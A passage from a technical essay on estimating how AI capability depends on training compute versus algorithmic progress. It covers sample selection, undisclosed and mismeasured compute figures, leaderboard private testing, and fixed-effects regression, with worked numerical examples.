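| High compute, poor algorithms | The lab shelves an expensive disappointment | +0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1× |
| Low compute, good algorithms | The analyst drops small models that learned from larger ones | +0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1× |

The first two filters could easily operate together. If both were complete, the only models left would be those with high compute and poor algorithms or low compute and good algorithms. The correlation between compute and algorithm quality would be −1, and compute would appear to have no effect.

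Real filters let through some models they are meant to exclude, so actual biases should be smaller. Only a little over half the models in the 2025 benchmark paper met the criteria for notability, which suggests the panel includes many ordinary ones. The estimated total is still 0.78 a year in every row of the table, so a trend forecast would be unaffected as long as the filter stayed the same relative to the frontier.

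The inclusion criteria have changed, however. An older version, in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. The current citation threshold also favours older models, which have had more time to collect citations. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, while less prominent ones can take months. The newest part of the database may therefore contain an unusually high share of leading models, which would make recent progress look too fast until the others are added.

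When a lab releases a model in several sizes, the database is also more likely to include the version that used the most compute. This is selection on compute, so it does not necessarily bias the slope, but leaving out recent small models makes the estimate less precise.

### Samples of frontier models

Forecasters often restrict a panel to frontier models, but "frontier" has two meanings. In Epoch AI's database, a frontier model is one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out, regardless of its results. Other analyses use only the models that set a record for capability, which is a very strict form of selection on results.

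A sample of record-setting models is the right one for forecasting how capable the leading system will be next year. The thousands of models that were never close to leading are of no use for this forecast, and adding them could make it worse.

The same sample gives a poor estimate of the return to compute. Suppose the current record is a log-odds of 1. One lab matches it with 10²⁶ FLOP and ordinary algorithms, and another with 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms that are ten times as efficient. A third lab uses 10²⁵ FLOP and ordinary algorithms, so its model reaches only 0.2 and the analyst leaves it out. Comparing the two remaining models suggests that ten times more compute brings no benefit, although it actually raises the log-odds by 0.8.

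In a large panel of this kind, the regression would attribute nearly all of the yearly 0.78 to the date. Its trend forecast would be fine, but it would wrongly predict that progress continues at full speed with compute frozen. It would forecast a rise in score from 50% to 83% in two years, when the correct figure in the example is 65%. Real record-setters don't all have the same score at a given date, so with real data the regression would still detect some of compute's effect. The family slopes that Ho and colleagues use avoid this bias because they come from whole families, not just the record-setters.

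Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, show how much this choice can matter, although they study the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them. Their main sample excludes any model that scored worse and cost more to run than an earlier one. In this sample, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science knowledge and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. They don't conclude that the rest of the industry improved more slowly, because developers also compete on speed and abilities that these tests don't measure.

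### The estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year

The highest recent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from an even more narrowly selected sample, in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once someone has reached it. This includes savings from training on the outputs of stronger models. Catch-up progress affects how soon less wealthy developers can reproduce a dangerous capability, but it doesn't show how fast better algorithms would advance the frontier if compute stayed fixed.

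The method is essentially the direct matching that Ho and colleagues used as a check, but with minimum scores (thresholds) instead of narrow bands of capability. Scher took the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates from Epoch AI. Each line runs through the models that successively lowered the compute needed to reach a threshold. The table shows some of Scher's results.

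| Score to reach | Models used for the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |

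The median across thresholds is 16-fold a year. The figure of roughly 60-fold is an average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using weights that Scher chose by judgement. It relies heavily on the threshold score of 45, without which the same weights would give about 25-fold.

Several features of the sample push the estimate upwards. One is that the dataset lacks weaker early models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 but is missing because it has no compute estimate. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is therefore the starting point for the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Some of the later savings at the lowest thresholds come from replacing a model that scored far above them.

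The method also keeps whichever models have the lowest recorded compute, so it tends to select models whose compute was recorded too low. Suppose ten models reach a threshold over a year, all needed the same compute, and their recorded figures are typically off by a factor of two. The lowest figure would on average be about a third of the true one, which would look like nearly threefold progress. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold because a couple of models had wrong compute figures, which he then corrected.

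Comparisons between labs can produce even larger errors, because the method treats a gap between two labs as a change over time. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less estimated compute. As Scher points out, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. The same error explains the rate of 5¹² a year implied by Grok 4 and GPT-5. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, which brought in Grok 4, the compute needed to score 50 appeared to fall by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year.

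Stricter standards for compute estimates can have a large effect in the other direction. Restricting the data to estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident shrinks the yearly fall at a score of 10 from 70-fold to 1.2-fold. The median over all thresholds changes much less, from 16-fold to 13-fold.

One reader replied that the results depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher removed both, the first result fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the second stayed at 16-fold. The reader conceded the point but still preferred the median, and added that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks. Many newer models are also reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering, and the training figures don't include it.

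Another reader objected that some scores for older models were estimates of unclear origin. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, again gave a median of about 17-fold. The median is therefore a fairly robust description of catch-up in this dataset, while the higher figure is much less robust.

Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 29 September 2026. The first critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall, so the two disagreed much less about the outcome than about the method. A fair check would need scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

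### Scores that labs choose to publish

Labs can also influence which scores an analyst sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a voting website whose ratings some forecasters use to measure capability. The comparisons covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and choose which one to release, and it didn't require them to publish the other scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

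The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck in the voting, the top score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. If the versions really did differ and the lab released the best one, part of its advantage would be real. But Singh and colleagues report that the site didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

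In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, disputes the claim that private testing can raise a rating by more than 100 points, arguing that the numbers behind the claim have nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. It has also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest test score. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this misses the main problem, since a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores best.

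The companies also received very different amounts of data. Google and OpenAI got an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all user prompts and votes. In an experiment, increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed their model less often than others. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't make the counts wrong.

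Private testing distorts a panel's estimates in the same way as training on test-like tasks. The size of the distortion depends on which labs test privately and how quickly the practice spreads. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Analysts could then average the scores across versions, or at least account for how many versions the company tried.

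### Models with no compute figure

The third filter has become a serious problem because the leading labs disclose so little. König and colleagues noted in June 2026 that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even parameter counts secret. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on compute used after the main training run to estimate a trend. This gap matters for reasoning models because much of their improvement comes from that later training.

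Scher's appendices allow a rough count of models for late 2025. One analysis covers models with a known price, and the others cover models with a compute estimate. All the models are scored on the same index.

| Score on the index | Models with a price | Models with any compute estimate | Models with a confident or likely estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 139 | 89 | 80 |
| 30 or more | 74 | 35 | 31 |
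| 50 or more | 36 | 12 | 10 |
| 60 or more | 15 | 5 | 3 |

At the lowest threshold, the number of models with any compute estimate is 64% of the number with a price, but at the highest it is only 33%. These are not exact shares, because the two groups may not overlap completely. They also count models rather than FLOP, so if the models without estimates are larger than the others, as seems likely for leading closed models, more than two-thirds of the compute used for the top group is missing. Many of the estimates come from outsiders rather than the labs.

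Dropping the models without a figure is safe if the chance of having one depends only on compute and date. The pattern in the table is compatible with that, since larger models tend to score higher. But the secretive labs may also have better algorithms, in which case the panel would lose models that are high on both compute and quality. That would make estimated algorithmic progress too high, as in the four-type example.

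Growing secrecy can have the opposite effect. Suppose the best labs published their compute at the start of a three-year panel but gradually stopped, so that by the end the remaining models' algorithms were only half as efficient as the industry average. In the worked example, this would lower the log-odds by 0.24, or 0.08 a year, so the estimated annual algorithmic gain would be 0.22 instead of 0.30. The overall direction of the bias from undisclosed compute is therefore uncertain.

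Missing models can also distort catch-up estimates in either direction. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of performance first and may have used less compute. If its compute were known to be lower, Grok 3 would no longer be the starting point and the line would be less steep. Including a secret model that later reached the same score with little compute would make the line steeper.

### Weighting, Heckman's model and bounds

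Statisticians have three main ways to deal with selection. Each requires information about the models left out.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each model in the panel a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being included. Suppose a panel includes only a quarter of the models with low compute and poor algorithms, but every other model. The correlation between compute and algorithm quality in the panel is about −0.3. Counting each model with low compute and poor algorithms four times restores the correlation to zero.

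Weighting works if recorded characteristics explain a model's chance of entering the panel and every type of model has some chance. It can correct for selection on results if the missing models' results are known. It could therefore plausibly correct for some undisclosed compute, because analysts usually know the score, date and developer of a model whose compute is secret. But they would have to assume that, among otherwise similar models, labs don't hide compute because it is especially high or low. Weighting can't correct for the absence of a lab that never discloses anything, because the panel contains none of its models to weight. Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because nobody outside the lab has a list of them.

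James Heckman's selection model allows unrecorded factors to affect both entry and results. It uses one equation for whether a model gets in and another for its score, and assumes that the errors in the two follow a joint normal distribution. Among models in the panel, the average result is then

$$a + r\log_{10}C + g\,t + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here z measures how likely a model is to enter, ρ is the correlation between the two errors, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the results. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The final term is the selection bias, and including an estimate of it in the regression removes the bias.

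With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, a model with a 98% chance of entering the panel has an expected bias of 0.01. For a model with a 16% chance, the expected bias is 0.31, about as much as a year of algorithmic progress in the worked example. A filter on results therefore inflates the scores of small models relative to large ones.

In practice, the method also needs a variable that affects whether a model enters the panel but is otherwise unrelated to its result. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution. If an evaluator with a limited budget chose at random which models to test, that choice would qualify. A law requiring labs in one country to report compute might help, but only if those labs didn't differ from foreign ones in unrecorded ways. Popularity would not qualify, because good models attract more attention.

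The usual version of Heckman's model suits the second filter better than the third, because it assumes that the analyst knows the untested models' compute and lacks only their scores. For leading closed models, the analyst typically has the scores but not the compute.

Bounds require the fewest assumptions, because the analyst doesn't have to guess why data are missing. The analyst finds the lowest and highest estimates that the missing values could produce. If a quarter of all models have no score and the rest average 60%, the true average must be between 45% and 70%, because the missing scores can't be below zero or above 100%.

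Compute has no such natural limits, so the analyst has to set them. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a log-odds of 0, and a closed model released at the same time has 1.6. If the closed model used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the slope between them is 0.8 to 1.6 per tenfold increase in compute. Even with these bounds, part of the slope may reflect better algorithms.

The assumptions behind bounds are easier to meet in AI panels than those behind the other two methods, because a lab's chips, spending and training time limit how much compute it could have used. But bounds give a wide range. With compute estimates for only about a third of the top models, the range for the return to compute could include values that imply very different forecasts of a slowdown. Narrowing it requires better information about how much compute each closed model could have used.

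## Errors in recorded compute and spending

A model's recorded compute may be wrong by a factor of three or more. For most leading closed models, the figure is an outsider's estimate. Random errors make compute appear to improve results less than it does, while errors that vary with a model's date or results can bias the estimated effect in either direction.

### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes several methods for estimating compute. If a lab has published the size of its model and dataset, analysts calculate the number of operations with the 6ND formula. For a mixture-of-experts model, they count only the parameters active for each token.

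If the lab has described its hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Large training runs usually reach 30 to 50%. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. With a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilization of 30%, that comes to

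$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25\times10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Epoch AI had to assume both the utilization and the number format, which affects a chip's peak speed. For MedBERT, a medical language model, not knowing the number format could change the answer fourfold.

When a lab discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI advises against using these figures to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the figures were themselves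 estimated from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI also rates its confidence in each model's figures. Nine times out of ten, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" figure, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of about 31 of a "speculative" one.

### What the figure leaves out

The compute figure usually recorded for a model covers only the training run that produced it, plus any earlier model it was built on. It leaves out failed runs and experiments, which use most of a lab's research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods.

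Experiments can be left out when estimating the direct effect of compute, but the total effect depends on the whole research budget. Final-run compute could stand in for that budget if every lab devoted the same share to final runs, because a constant factor changes only the intercept of a logarithmic regression. But MiniMax devoted more than twice as large a share to final runs as OpenAI did.

The figure also leaves out the compute behind a teacher model. In distillation, a lab trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A distilled model can score far higher than its own training compute would suggest, so a panel with many small distilled models will make compute look less important. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would not fully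 solve this, because one teacher can help train many students.

Recorded training compute also excludes the compute that reasoning models use when answering. A model can score higher if it works for longer, even though its training compute hasn't changed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, excluded ten reasoning models from a panel of 809 because they had no data on this extra compute. When they included them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor.

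### A better model with less training compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 but probably used less compute in its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On the benchmark paper's original scale, Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09. That gap equals about a year of frontier progress, although the models were released about five months apart. If capability rose with compute at the average rate for the LLaMA families, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times as much compute to match GPT-5 without other improvements.

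Epoch AI's explanation is that labs changed how they divide their training compute. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which shapes how the model answers. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI gives a rough example of a lab that was spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the lab could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

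OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

A regression would attribute more than the whole improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to algorithms, because recorded compute fell. Much of this is right, since "algorithm quality" should include better training methods. But GPT-5 can also use more compute to answer a question, and its training methods came out of a growing research budget. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Whether GPT-5 shows progress with less compute or with more therefore depends on which compute the panel records.

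GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would be 56-fold over the same period. A forecaster who combines the capability of the best models with the compute of the biggest ones is therefore mixing data from two different groups of models. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing faster again, because labs could not keep scaling up post-training so quickly for much more than a year.

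### Why spending is a different variable

Spending is sometimes easier to find than compute, and analysts convert one into the other with

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Denain and Wu allow for a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A dollar buys 4.7 times as much compute at the highest utilization and lowest price as at the lowest utilization and highest price. Spending figures can also be vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

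Prices also change over time. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, and an analyst uses spending in place of compute in the worked example. The date coefficient then includes the benefit of cheaper chips. The spending needed for a fixed score falls 3.3-fold a year, but better algorithms alone would reduce it only 2.4-fold.

Two labs may also pay different prices for the same chips. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. The prices they charge Anthropic may depend on their other dealings with the company.

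Total spending also includes the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, compared with at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. If those minimums are close to the true amounts, this spending grew about 4.9-fold, faster than the total. The exact split is unknown because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

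Counting the chips a company owns can also misstate how much compute it uses. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

### How random errors shrink the return to compute

Suppose the recorded value of log₁₀ C is the true value plus a random error e, with standard deviation σₑ. As before, w is the standard deviation of true log compute around its trend. If the error is unrelated to everything else, it makes recorded compute vary more without making results vary with it. The regression then finds

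$$\hat r = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{recorded compute},\ \text{log-odds})}{\text{Var}(\text{recorded compute})} = r\,\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where the covariance and variance are also measured around the trend. The fraction is always below one, so the estimated return is too close to zero. Statisticians call this attenuation. More models do not reduce it, because each new one brings its own error.

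If a 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way, σₑ is about 0.3. The table shows how much of the true slope remains for each of Epoch AI's ratings.

| Rating | σₑ | Slope remaining if w = 1.0 | Slope remaining if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.3 | 92% | 64% |
| Likely | 0.6 | 74% | 31% |
| Speculative | 0.9 | 55% | 16% |

A panel that mixes university and frontier models might have a spread of 1.0, meaning that compute is typically a factor of ten above or below its trend. Comparing models from the same lab removes the differences between labs and might reduce the spread to 0.4. It also removes errors that a lab's models share, such as the same wrong guess about utilization, but not errors specific to each model. The comparison can therefore increase attenuation, even though it is designed to reduce confounding.

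The date coefficient gains what the return to compute loses. In the worked example, compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so

$$\hat g = g + 0.6\,(r - \hat r)$$

If recording errors shrink the slope to 64% of its true value, the estimated return is 0.51 instead of 0.80, and the estimated yearly algorithmic gain is 0.47 instead of 0.30. The compute needed for a fixed score would then appear to fall 8.4-fold a year, when it actually falls 2.4-fold. If the slope shrinks only to 92%, the compute needed would appear to fall 2.9-fold a year.

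The distorted values nearly match those of the rival model in the earlier comparison, which had a return of 0.5 and a yearly gain of 0.48. Errors typical of "confident" compute figures could therefore produce nearly all of the disagreement about what happens if compute stops growing. As with selection, the estimated total would stay at 0.78 a year.

### Errors that are not random

The estimated return to compute is unaffected if every figure in the panel is half the true value, but it can be too low or too high if the errors depend on a model's size. If outsiders overestimate the compute of the largest models, so that a true tenfold gap looks twentyfold, the estimated return in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.6. If they instead miss part of that compute and the gap looks only fivefold, the estimate rises to about 1.1.

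Omissions that grow over time affect the date coefficient. If compute grows fourfold a year but recorded compute grows only threefold, perhaps because labs do more post-training that nobody counts, the estimated algorithmic gain rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The yearly fall in the compute needed then appears to be 3.2-fold.

Some random errors, called Berkson errors, cause no attenuation. An analyst who knows the hardware but not the utilization may assume 40% utilization for every lab. If true utilization varies around 40% independently of recorded compute, the estimated slope is still correct on average. Unlike in the earlier case, the true values are scattered around the recorded ones, so recorded compute varies less than true compute.

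Estimating compute from benchmark scores is a more serious problem because it can hide algorithmic progress altogether. If a new model's algorithms are twice as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve, it will score as well as one of those models would with twice the compute. The method will then record twice the compute the new model actually used, and the regression will show no improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, so algorithmic progress would probably have made the estimate too high.

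### The case of GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in the best models came from compute. They compared Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% on the knowledge and reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In their regression, log-odds rose by 0.789 for each tenfold increase in compute. They recorded 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5, a gap of 3.7 orders of magnitude, so the estimated contribution of compute was 0.789 × 3.7, or 2.9. They concluded that scaling alone could account for all of the improvement.

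The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai that Mertens and colleagues describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently based on its benchmark scores. The largest figure in that list was 4.6 × 10²⁶, for Grok-3.

Recorded compute can also be checked against estimates based on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. At 40% utilization, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows the contribution of compute recalculated for each figure, with the slope held at 0.789.

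| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Contribution of compute | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.ai | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Hardware, high estimate | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Epoch AI's largest figure for any model | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Hardware, low estimate | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The last row deserves the least weight because its compute figure probably comes from benchmark scores. With any of the lower figures, compute is still the largest contributor, but it no longer accounts for the whole improvement.

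Holding the slope fixed is a simplification, because if the website's figures are too high for large models in general, correcting them would also raise the slope. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a slope of 0.9 would bring the contribution back to 2.5. The slope's standard error is 0.19, so statistical uncertainty alone gives the contribution at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.3. The data therefore can't show whether compute accounts for half the improvement or all of it.

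Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. They report a contribution of 1.5 from compute and conclude that scaling is still the dominant source of frontier progress. Their table lists a total rise of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the two scores imply a rise of only about 1.8. If 1.8 is correct, compute would account for roughly 80% of the improvement.

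However, this check itself seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The recorded 10^25.8 FLOP matches the 6ND formula with all 671 billion parameters. With only the active parameters, as in Epoch AI's method, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10^24.5. If the slope is again held fixed, compute then contributes about 0.5 out of 1.8, and better algorithms account for most of the improvement. A full correction would require recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model in the panel and refitting the regression. Until someone does that, the check gives little support to the claim that compute dominates at the frontier.

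### Correcting for measurement error

If an analyst has two estimates of each model's compute with independent errors, x₁ and x₂, there is a simple correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{log-odds},\,x_2)}{\text{Cov}(x_1,\,x_2)}$$

The two estimates vary together only because both follow true compute, so their covariance is w², which excludes the error that caused attenuation. In the example with a spread of 0.4 and errors of 0.3, using this covariance raises the estimated return from 0.51 to the correct 0.80.

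It is hard to get two independent estimates of compute. One could come from counting operations and the other from hardware, but the labs that publish enough for both are the ones whose figures need the least correction. For closed models, two outsiders may rely on the same leak. If the estimates shared half of their error variance, the corrected return would be only 0.62. An estimate based on benchmark scores can't be used as either one, because its errors are related to the results.

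Simulation-extrapolation needs only one estimate, but the analyst must know how large its errors are. The analyst adds more random error to the compute figures, records how the slope shrinks, and extends the pattern back to zero error. In the example, the slope is 0.51 with the original error, 0.38 when the error variance is doubled and 0.30 when it is tripled. A quadratic curve through these points gives a slope of 0.70 at zero error. This recovers most of the loss, but not all, because the true relation isn't quadratic.

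A wrong guess about the size of the errors can matter more than the choice of curve. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with the exact attenuation formula, an analyst who assumes 0.2 gets a corrected return of 0.61, while one who assumes 0.4 gets 1.42. Epoch AI's confidence ratings are too broad to show which standard deviation to use, and they apply to the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, which may not be compute.

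An analyst can bound the return without knowing the size of the errors. Regressing results on compute gives a lower limit, because random errors in compute shrink the estimated slope. Regressing compute on results and inverting the slope gives an upper limit, because this attributes all the scatter to errors in compute. In the worked example, with an error in the results of 0.4 as in the collinearity example, the limits are 0.73 and 1.0 when the spread of compute is 1.0, and 0.51 and 2.05 when the spread is 0.4.

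The first range is narrow enough to improve a forecast of a slowdown, but the second is too wide to help much. Both are valid only if the errors are random and labs with better algorithms don't systematically use more or less compute. If they do, the true return can be outside both ranges even when every compute figure is exact.

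## Comparing models within a lab, and pooling labs that differ

Comparing models only with others from the same lab can remove some of the bias that arises when labs with better algorithms buy more compute. Economists do this with fixed effects, which are separate constants for each lab.

### Two labs and four models

Suppose two labs each release two models in the same year. The true return to compute is 0.8, as in the worked example, and lab A's algorithms always add 0.6 to the log-odds.

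| Lab | Training compute | Log-odds from compute | Log-odds from the lab's algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10²³ | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| B | 10²⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10²⁴ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | 10²⁵ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

A single line through all four models has a slope of 1.1, which is too high. Within each lab, however, ten times more compute raises the log-odds by exactly 0.8. The fixed-effects regression uses only these comparisons:

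$$\text{log-odds} = a_{\text{lab}} + r\log_{10}C + g\,t + \text{error}$$

A fit with a separate constant for each lab gives the correct return of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6 between the constants. Lab A's advantage is equivalent to having 10^(0.6/0.8), or about 5.6, times as much compute.

The economist Yair Mundlak introduced this method to the study of production in 1961, although Clifford Hildreth had suggested it more than a decade earlier. Mundlak recalls in *Plowing Through the Data* that he was studying family farms in Israeli cooperative villages. Every farm in a village had started with the same resources, yet their incomes diverged. Some farmers were better managers, but no data set recorded management, so Mundlak gave each farmer a separate constant.

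An unrecorded factor causes this kind of bias only if the producer knows about it and acts on it, as with the better oven in the bakery example. *Static Panel Data Models* (Arellano, 2009) contrasts such factors with unpredictable rain, which affects a farm's harvest but not its hiring and so only adds noise. For an AI lab, the equivalent of rain is luck in a training run that the lab discovers after choosing how much compute to use.

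### What a constant leaves in

A constant for each lab removes only an advantage that stays the same across that lab's models. Suppose lab A makes a breakthrough between its two models. The breakthrough adds 0.4 to the second model's log-odds and also leads the lab to train that model with ten times more compute. The second model reaches 1.8 instead of 1.4, and the fixed-effects estimate rises to 1.0.

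The pooled estimate would be 1.3, so fixed effects still help here, but they can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the labs began with equally good algorithms, and lab A used 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP only because it was richer. With the same breakthrough, the pooled slope is 0.92 and the fixed-effects slope is still 1.0. The fixed effects removed the difference in compute between the labs, which was the most useful variation in the data because it came from wealth and had nothing to do with algorithms. Attenuation also tends to be worse in comparisons within labs.

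Luck can also cause bias if it affects how much compute a lab uses later. Suppose two labs release models of the same size, and one scores 0.2 above expectations while the other scores 0.2 below. The lucky lab raises more money and trains its next model with ten times as much compute, while the unlucky lab uses only about three times as much. The extra compute adds 0.8 to the first lab's score and 0.4 to the second's. If luck doesn't affect the second pair of scores, the recorded gains are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A regression with constants for labs and periods would then estimate that extra compute has no effect.

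To rule this out, the analyst has to assume strict exogeneity, meaning that a model's error is unrelated to the compute of the lab's past, present and future models. This is a strong assumption, because a good release helps a lab pay for the compute used in its next model.

The assumption also becomes harder to defend as the panel gets longer. In his 1961 article, Mundlak assumed only that management "does not change considerably over time", and only over periods of a few years. Millimet and Bellemare (2025), in *On the (Mis) Use of the Fixed Effects Estimator*, show that adding years to a panel can make an estimate both more precise and more biased. Using a single constant for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 amounts to assuming that the company already had the reasoning methods behind GPT-5 when it released GPT-4.

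One alternative is first-differencing, in which the analyst compares each model only with its predecessor. A lab's advantage then has to stay roughly constant only between two releases, rather than over the whole panel. In the cases Millimet and Bellemare analyse, first-differencing is less biased than fixed effects when a lab's advantage changes slowly. It would not help with the breakthrough above, which came between two consecutive models. Millimet and Bellemare recommend reporting several estimators, because disagreement between them is a sign that the statistical model is wrong.

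### A regression on 809 models

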